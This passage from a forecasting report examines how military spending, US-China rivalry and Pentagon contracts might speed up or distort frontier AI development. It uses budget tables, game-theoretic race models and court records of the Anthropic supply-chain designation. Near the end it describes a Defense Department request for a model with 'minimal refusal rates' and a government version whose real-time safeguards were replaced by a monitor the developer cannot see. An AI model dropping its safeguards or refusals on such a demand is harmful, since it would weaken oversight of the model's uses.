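| AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | 5–30% | $2.3–13.8 billion |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (secret) | $2.4 billion | 0–50% | $0–1.2 billion |
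| AI "pace-setting projects" | $0.5 billion | 50–100% | $0.3–0.5 billion |
| Total | $102.5 billion | 2–16% | $2.6–16.6 billion |

The top of the range is about 2.3% of the four technology companies' capital spending. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the infrastructure line, so a forecaster could improve the estimate by finding out who gets to use the computers.

Without reconciliation, these lines would probably provide well under $1 billion. The DoD can still buy AI software from its operating accounts, but those also pay for training and fuel. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) argues that the war on Iran has drained the operating accounts and that the White House's $87.6 billion emergency request in June included no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey acknowledges working for a company that sells such software and has an interest in the outcome.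 Still, the mechanism is plausible, so a war can reduce military spending on AI in the short run.

### From dollars to weeks

A small share of investment can be converted into time. Suppose the computing power ("compute") available to frontier developers grows by a factor g each year, so that after t years it is C₀gᵗ. If military money adds a fraction x every year, the total becomes (1 + x)C₀gᵗ. Any given level then arrives earlier by

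Δ = ln(1 + x) / ln(g) years.

If a dollar always bought the same amount of compute, the 77% growth in capital spending would make g equal to 1.77. Chips improve, so compute grows faster than spending. The right-hand column below uses g = 2.5, which assumes that a dollar buys about 40% more compute each year.

| Extra compute from military money | Weeks earlier, g = 1.77 | Weeks earlier, g = 2.5 |
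| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 33% | 26 | 16 |
| 58% | 42 | 26 |

The four awards of July 2025, at their full value, would bring compute forward by about half a day. Granting the 2027 request in full would bring it forward by between a day and two weeks. To bring it forward by half a year, military money would have to add 33% to frontier investment at the slower growth rate, or about $240 billion a year on top of $725 billion. At the faster rate, it would have to add 58%.

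Several of the assumptions raise the estimated speed-up. The formula counts every military dollar as additional, though some would replace private money. It also assumes that the military pays the same fraction every year. The effect of a single large purchase fades as private investment grows. In October, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth described a request for about $50 billion for autonomous weapons as a one-time investment, according to Executive Gov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. If transformative AI depends on new ideas as well as compute, the speed-up is smaller still.

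The growth assumption is the one most likely to understate the military's effect. If compute grew by only 20% a year, an extra 9.5% would be enough to gain half a year. If a collapse in investor confidence slowed growth to that rate and cut the four companies' capital spending to $360 billion, about $34 billion a year in military money could provide that gain. That is less than the infrastructure request alone, but the money would still have to go to frontier developers every year, and Congress might share the investors' doubts.

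### Early demand, loans and land

A buyer's influence can exceed its share of the market, because a small order that comes early, or that the buyer guarantees, can persuade other people to invest. This happened with Boeing's first jet airliner and the integrated circuit. But frontier developers in 2026 already have tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so a military guarantee changes fewer decisions. Such a guarantee would matter much more in a slump.

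Speeding up frontier AI with military money also requires a dependable buyer, and the DoD has not been one. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time money undercuts the stable signals that encourage private investment. Only half of the previous reconciliation money had been obligated almost a year after Congress passed it. Programmes that rely on such money also get no extension when the government runs on a stopgap budget.

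Government loans could finance more investment per dollar of public spending than contracts. The DoD's Office of Strategic Capital has authority to lend $200 billion, and the reconciliation request includes $20 billion to cover the expected cost to the government, so each dollar of subsidy would support up to ten dollars of lending. However, the loans are for supply chains and critical technologies in general, so they could as easily fund rare-earth mines as data centres.

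Land and electricity may matter more than any of this, because a developer with money and chips can still have to wait for a grid connection. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that the Army is moving ahead with data centres after its call for ideas drew 200 proposals. The fullest description of the planned leases of Army land is in *AI Fortresses Rising Inside U.S. Bases*, from the partisan outlet Conservative Free Press, so the details need checking. It reports that private companies would build and own centres on at least four Army posts under 50-year leases. They would pay the Army in computing power instead of cash and could sell the rest on the open market. The centre at Fort Bliss in Texas would open in 2027 and the one at Dugway in Utah in 2029. The Air Force is offering more than 3,000 acres on five other bases.

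A count of AI contracts would include none of this, but the same formula applies. If base land let developers use 5% more compute than they otherwise could, they would reach a given level three to four weeks earlier. To reach it half a year earlier, they would need bases to supply at least a quarter of all frontier compute (at the slower growth rate, a third extra is a quarter of the new total), and that share would have to be compute nobody could have built elsewhere. A handful of sites is unlikely to supply that much by 2030.

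Land and permits granted on security grounds would count only partly, because the administration also wants data centres for economic reasons and might have found sites for them anyway.

### How military interest could delay AI

Armed forces compete with private developers for chips. If chip factories are running at full capacity, $46 billion of government computers would come partly out of the developers' supply. At most, developers would lose about 6% of their compute and reach a given level of compute four to six weeks later. The same purchase would speed them up by almost exactly as much if all the chips were additional and developers could use them. So the purchase could speed developers up or slow them down, depending on how tight the chip market is and who controls the computers.

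Researchers are scarcer than chips. A scientist who moves to classified work can't publish, so colleagues without a clearance can't build on the results. Suppose 3% of the leading researchers moved, research slowed in proportion, and research accounts for half of all progress. Progress would then be 1.5% slower, and a goal five years away would be delayed by about four weeks. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how losing a few people could cancel the benefit of several per cent more money. The military would cause no such loss by hiring people who would never have worked on frontier AI.

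Export controls are a less certain source of delay. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, largely because the Chinese military could use them. This slows Chinese developers, but the arrival date of transformative AI depends on whichever developer builds it first. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael told senators in May that the American lead was six to 12 months. If he is right, slowing Chinese developers mostly widens that lead without changing the arrival date. The controls may even bring the date slightly closer by leaving more chips for American buyers. They would delay transformative AI if a Chinese laboratory would otherwise have built it first, or if they cost chipmakers enough revenue to slow the development of new chips.

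A war over Taiwan could slow frontier AI far more than all of these. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and replacements would take years to build. Existing chips would keep working, so AI would continue to improve, but the growth in compute would slow sharply. If such a war had a 10% chance of starting before transformative AI and would delay it by two years, the expected delay would be about ten weeks, which is more than any plausible speedup from current military budgets.

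But most of that delay doesn't count towards the claim in this forecast, because China and the United States could fight over Taiwan even if no army had any use for AI. If military demand for AI accounted for a tenth of the risk of war, it would cause about one week of expected delay.

### An estimate for the money route

Neither current military contracts nor the most ambitious budget request is large enough to speed up frontier AI by half a year, so a speedup that large would take an unusual scenario. There is perhaps a 15% chance of a slump in private investment, and perhaps a 15% chance that large and lasting military support for general models would follow one, which gives about a 2% chance of both. A major war that leads a government to spend heavily on frontier AI without losing its chip supply might add 1% or 2%, and military help with land and power might add about 1%.

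That comes to roughly 5%, well below the historical starting point. The lower figure is reasonable because most of the historical successes began when private buyers were few or hesitant. The chance of a delay of half a year or more through the routes above is perhaps 2% or 3%, mainly because military demand for AI would so rarely cause a Taiwan war.

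## Whether fear of a rival's military drives the race

Armed forces can affect the path to transformative AI without buying anything, and this influence would not appear in military budgets. If American leaders expect China's military to gain a decisive advantage from advanced AI, they may leave frontier developers unregulated, or reject a slowdown they would otherwise have accepted.

Fear of a rival's military accelerates or distorts AI development only if it leads to decisions that commercial competition and economic rivalry would not have produced anyway. Plenty of evidence shows that American politicians and executives talk about a race with China, but it is much harder to find a decision that this talk changed.

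### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state arms to protect itself, and its rival arms in response because it cannot tell whether the first state is preparing to defend itself or to attack. Both can end up less safe even if neither wanted a fight.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI could make fear between military rivals especially intense. A government can count a rival's planes and missiles but has no comparable way to measure its AI, and tests of what models can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is ahead. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a small lead might also become decisive before the other side could respond. Some analysts worry that such a lead would let a state find and destroy its rival's nuclear submarines.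 The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligent attacker, but leaders who disagree with him might still race.

Disbelief in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could also reduce racing, since leaders have no reason to race towards something they don't believe in. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence.

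Fear of a rival can drive a race even when the fear is mistaken. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the example of long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned that their estimates were wrong, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A forecaster therefore has to estimate what Washington believes about China as well as what China is doing. But even after discovering the mistake, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so fear of being behind can't have been the only motive.

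### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to show how a race could become dangerous. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, and the losers' safety levels don't affect that probability because they never finish their AIs.

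Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Cutting corners helps a team less when μ is larger. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is always enough to overtake a stronger rival if μ is 0.5 but rarely enough if μ is 10.

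Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to draw level, so winning would be worth 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth the same amount, 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), so the follower gains nothing by cutting further. If enmity is 1, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

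Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. The figures below come from putting different values into Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows every capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
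| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. For example, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

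Surprisingly, in every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. When enmity is high, knowing every team's capability is at least as dangerous as knowing only one's own. This seems to imply that hostile governments should keep their AI progress secret.

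### How luck changes the advice on secrecy

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead modeled a race between two states in which luck affects the outcome. A state with a lead of d in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 65% chance if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins and the results match those of the earlier model.

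When luck matters more, cutting corners gives a smaller advantage, so states usually take fewer risks. States compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but abandon precautions to win if they discover they are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open information is safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, secrecy becomes safer when decisiveness (m) reaches about 6.

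The earlier argument for secrecy therefore holds only in races where a small lead nearly settles the outcome. Frontier AI may be such a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be highly decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which fairly describes how companies have improved their models. If transformative AI needs an idea nobody has had yet, luck matters more and openness looks better.

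They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests can cause one too, states take even fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version is closer to AI development, where several companies train and release powerful models at the same time.

These models apply to commercial as well as military rivalry. The "teams" could be two companies in San Francisco, and "enmity" could be a dislike of losing customers. The models show how rivalry can make developers faster and less careful, but a forecaster still has to work out how much of the rivalry is military.

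### Would two states ever agree to stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

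A simplified version of their game shows why an agreement is possible but fragile. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses is certain to win but runs the 15% risk of catastrophe, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15C. If its rival pauses, a state therefore does better to pause too when C is above about 2.3, i.e. when a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a win is good. But if its rival races, a state that pauses loses and still faces the risk, so racing is better. When C is above this threshold, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

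The threshold also depends on how bad it is to lose. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 because the loser shares some of the benefits, the threshold falls to about 1.3. Military rivalry probably matters most by making losing worse. A government can tolerate coming second if it expects to buy or copy its rival's commercial AI, but not if it expects the rival to use AI to disarm it.

In Roussel and colleagues' full model, a race is hardest to avoid when the two states are nearly level. The United States and China may be nearly level now. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, suggests that a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile won't use a risky technology before it has caught up.

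Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when they personally faced substantial risk. Their general appetite for risk didn't explain the choice, and their rivals' actions mattered more. This is weak evidence about how the US or Chinese government would act, because governments have advisers, laws and more time to think than participants in an experiment.

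Experts also take racing seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the harm from 24 AI risks over the next five years. The experts could read each other's reasons and revise their estimates over several rounds. On average, they gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody took extra precautions. This figure covers races between companies as well as states, so it can't be used as an estimate for military rivalry.

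### What Americans say about the race

American officials often cite competition with China as a reason to develop AI quickly or regulate it lightly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks). At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. He also said authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their "military, intelligence, and surveillance capabilities".

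Companies make similar arguments. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that it was important to take actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Most of these statements don't separate military from economic rivalry. Vance mentioned armed forces, but he was also defending an industry in the same speech. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" could refer to either. Such statements count as partly military at most under the earlier test for mixed motives.

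Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the argument that a country must give up safety rules to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks it assumes that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer. His main evidence against the first assumption is the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. Against the second, he argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Supporters of racing could reply that even a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI starts to improve itself. Whether they are right depends on how quickly a country could turn such a lead into power, which nobody has been able to test.

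### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Chinese leaders don't talk, at least in public, as if they were in such a contest. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying about the threat comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating it.

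Others think the race is real. Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of great-power rivalry, says AI is at the forefront of the fiercest such rivalry in history and believes the United States can win it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely so that it has a lead it can use for safety later. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to an announcement by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, of a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

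Alibaba's plan is good evidence that a Chinese company wants to build very advanced AI, but Alibaba has the same commercial reasons to do so as Google or Microsoft, so the plan is poor evidence of a military race. The Chinese state does influence what its companies work on. Abiri cites research by Angela Zhang arguing that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large companies towards core technologies, including AI, though that push could also have been economic policy.

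China's armed forces want AI, but their known uses for it, such as simulations and logistics, rely on existing models. A military can adopt many such tools even if its government has no interest in reaching general AI first.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, objects to the "arms race" label in *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* (2021), which Abiri lists as a challenge to the race narrative. Rendall and colleagues cite more recent work by Scharre, along with Fearon's, to argue that even brilliant inventions must go through procurement and production before they change anything. If so, the first country to build a powerful model may not gain a military advantage for years, and the reward for winning is smaller than the race rhetoric suggests.

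The sceptics have the better evidence on China's public behaviour so far. But public statements reveal little about secret plans, and a security dilemma can arise even if the two sides don't start racing at the same time. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

### Whether the rhetoric changed decisions

Abiri's clearest example of the race argument in lawmaking is a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Congress did not enact the moratorium, and California passed an AI law, SB 53, a few months later. Even if the moratorium had become law, military rivalry would have been only part of the reason, because technology companies also had commercial reasons to want it.

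Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 took effect. It treated existing AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership. But the president generally favours deregulation and might well have signed a similar order just to help business. Order 14179 also came before 1 January 2026, so it is part of both the actual and the counterfactual world.

A better test is a decision in which military and commercial motives conflict. Export controls on advanced chips are one example, because selling the chips to China brings in revenue but may help a military rival. The US government has repeatedly loosened the controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US hasn't consistently been racing. If fear of the Chinese military dominated American policy, these sales would be hard to explain.

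Frontier developers' spending is even easier to explain without the military, because their customers want better models and they compete directly with each other. Fear of China may help them win permits or avoid regulation, but they would be trying to build the next model anyway.

Military rivalry therefore probably has little effect on how hard companies try. It could have more effect on whether the government makes them stop, because people responsible for national security would make that decision.

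### Whether current wars feed the race

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that wars between smaller states, or between a large state and a small one, are also likely to accelerate competition in military AI among the great powers. They describe such wars as testing grounds, where one army tries out an AI system and others, seeing that it works, hurry to build their own. They report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge through a network, and that 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

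The judgment is plausible, but it covers only the direction of the effect. Kempkey and colleagues warn that by "likely" they mean that an effect probably exists, not that it is large. Their evidence on how military skills spread is mostly about drones. In Mexico, for example, drone attacks by cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, but Kempkey and colleagues note that what has spread so far is human skill rather than knowledge of AI.

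The war in Ukraine gives armies a strong reason to want better drones, but those run on small, specialised models. Demand for drones is therefore weak evidence that military rivalry drives the race to build frontier models. A war can also take money away from general AI, as the war on Iran may have done.

A war could matter much more if a general model visibly decided a battle. It might then have an effect like that of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority before the launch and raised it afterwards. The first American satellite reached orbit within four months. The war on Iran has not clearly had such an effect. The AI that helped select targets was American, so it is more likely to have alarmed Beijing than Washington.

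Smaller wars could also affect safety. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that an army under pressure might deploy an AI system before it is reliable. They call this the most speculative part of their work, and armies' strong interest in predictable weapons is another reason to doubt it.

### Whether rivalry blocks a slowdown

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

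*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology that could cause a disaster and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm compares the proportional gain in profit from continuing with the risk of disaster. If another year of development would raise profits by 20% and carry a 5% risk of disaster, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 30% for the same gain, the firm prefers to stop only if its rival also stops.

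If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. When firms find out slowly, a firm that stops lets its rival continue unopposed in the meantime. If the delay is very long, it is possible that neither firm ever stops. The race always ends in disaster if each firm thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops. Better monitoring can make things worse when the firms trust each other moderately, because each then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

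The model is about firms, although Fudenberg and Koh say it may also apply to the United States and China. American developers could let in the same auditors, and a court could enforce a contract between them, but neither is possible between the United States and China. Military rivalry makes this worse, because a government that considers AI a weapon has reason to hide its progress and to suspect its rival of doing the same.

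In September, Amodei publicly called for restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment. A company can admit evaluators without falling behind, so these commitments don't show that either company would slow down alone.

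President Trump played down the calls. According to coverage cited by Rendall and colleagues, he said that reining in AI required only a smart president, and he insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Later that month, he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could make development safer, but they don't require anyone to slow down.

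The president cited rivalry with China, which is evidence that the rivalry makes a slowdown harder but not proof that it was decisive. Hassabis's condition was that every competitor pause, and most of his strongest competitors are American. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies a race model to the accord, divides the incentive to race into impatience for profits, harm that a company ignores because it falls on others, and the contest itself. Of these, only the contest could be military, and companies compete mainly for a commercial prize.

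A more revealing test would come if the leading American companies agreed to pause and asked the government to enforce the agreement. If the White House then refused because of the Chinese military, rivalry would clearly have blocked a slowdown.

Talks between Washington and Beijing could weaken the obstacle. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, talks would help most if they let each side find out quickly that the other had stopped. A general exchange of views would help less, although it could build some trust. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with research on AI safety, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. They point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

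### An estimate for the rivalry route

Military rivalry could bring transformative AI forward by half a year mainly by preventing a slowdown of at least that length. A forecaster can estimate the chance of this by comparing how likely such a slowdown is with and without military demand for AI. If no army wanted AI after 1 January 2026, the chance of such a slowdown among the leading developers might be 20%. It wouldn't be much higher, because companies would still compete, the two countries would still be economic rivals, and this administration would still dislike regulation. In the actual world, the chance might be 12%.

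The difference of 8 percentage points is the chance that rivalry prevents a slowdown minus the chance that it causes one. Rivalry could cause one if, for instance, both governments came to fear an uncontrolled system in the other's hands more than losing the race. If the chance of rivalry causing a slowdown is 1%, the chance that it prevents one, and thereby accelerates transformative AI, is 9%. These inputs are rough judgments, and the result could easily be half or twice as large. Even so, rivalry looks more likely than military money to speed up AI, because a government can refuse a pause without spending anything up front.

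Distortion can be estimated by comparing the chance that the United States adopts binding federal safety rules for frontier developers before transformative AI arrives, with and without military rivalry. That chance might be 45% without rivalry and 30% with it, which gives roughly a 15% chance that rivalry makes development less safe or less open. The failure of the moratorium on state laws is a reason not to go above 15%. A military shock comparable to Sputnik would be a reason to raise both estimates sharply.

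## What military customers ask of AI models and their makers

A military customer can ask a frontier developer to change what its model refuses to do, what the contract forbids, who works on the model and what the company may publish. These requests matter to the forecast only if they change the general model that other customers use, or how the company develops it.

The DoD has asked for fewer refusals and fewer limits on use, and in 2026 it punished a developer that turned it down. No public evidence yet shows that its requests have changed a general model.

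### Where a request enters the model

Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, which is the expensive part. They then train it on examples of good behaviour, so that it follows instructions and refuses some of them. Next, they add safeguards around the finished model, such as classifiers (programs that detect harmful activity and can block it). Finally, customers agree to a usage policy.

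A developer can change the later stages for one customer without changing the model everyone else uses. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, which the DoD began using in March 2025. Judge Rita Lin described the differences in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene in real time, while Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The usage policy for the DoD was also looser and allowed offensive cyber operations.

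The table lists six ways in which a military customer could affect development.

| What changes | Typical request | What would carry the effect to the general model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model behaviour | Refuse less often | The developer changes training that all versions share |
| Usage terms | Allow every lawful use | The developer relaxes its terms for all customers |
| Secrecy | Keep uses and failures classified | The people who test the general model never learn about the failures |
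| Security rules | Use cleared staff and approved buildings | The company applies the rules to teams that train the general model |
| Staffing | Send engineers to work with the DoD | The same people help set behaviour or safety rules for every version |
| Choice of research | Build military prototypes | The company drops other work, or builds the results into the general model |

Secrecy could affect safety even if the models stay separate, because Anthropic would know less about its model's faults with the DoD as a customer than with a bank. Anthropic can't read the DoD's prompts, so it learns about a failure on a classified network only if the DoD reports it.

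The DoD vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Similar security rules for the teams that train general models would make theft harder, but they could exclude foreign researchers.

The effect of staffing is just as hard to predict. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the head of OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives used to be deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary. Someone with that background might persuade a company to accommodate the DoD, or might write limits that the DoD takes seriously.

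Research priorities have probably changed least. The DoD's 2025 contracts were for agentic workflows, but commercial customers want AI agents too, so the developers would have built them anyway.

### What the contract records show

In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract records, many of them heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". In all four agreements, the company and the DoD share data with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department.

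The records are good evidence of close work on military prototypes. They don't show whether the same engineers changed the general models, or whether the companies used anything they learned from the DoD to train those models.

The most specific request is in an amended OpenAI contract numbered P00003. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the DoD wanted a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would decline as few requests as possible.

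OpenAI and the DoD deny that OpenAI agreed to this. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the wording came from a draft that the DoD proposed and OpenAI rejected. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is labeled a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The DoD may have released the wrong file.

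Whichever account is right, Evans's denial confirms that the DoD asked for minimal refusals. The records don't show how few refusals count as "minimal," which refusals the term covers, or whether OpenAI ever built such a version. When Biddle's articles appeared, The Intercept was still waiting for the other three developers' contracts for classified networks.

Asking for fewer refusals can be reasonable. A model trained for the public might refuse to explain how a nerve agent spreads, which an army medic needs to know. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. A request to stop refusing unlawful or reckless orders would be much more worrying, and the phrase "minimal refusal rates" could describe either request.

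### How Anthropic lost the DoD as a customer

For about two years the DoD used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the DoD discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform. The DoD told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei and Michael, the DoD's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address.

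Michael objected that Anthropic wanted a role in operational decisions. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the DoD would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of it. Otherwise, the DoD would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the company's restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

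The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the DoD up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had never affected a government mission.

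Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost during the transition.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. One of them, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it.

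The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, applies to "any person" who might manipulate a product. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation during an active military conflict. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation in September. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic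 asked the full court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

For now, the DoD can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work, but it can't stop those contractors from using Claude for other business. The rest of the government can still buy it.

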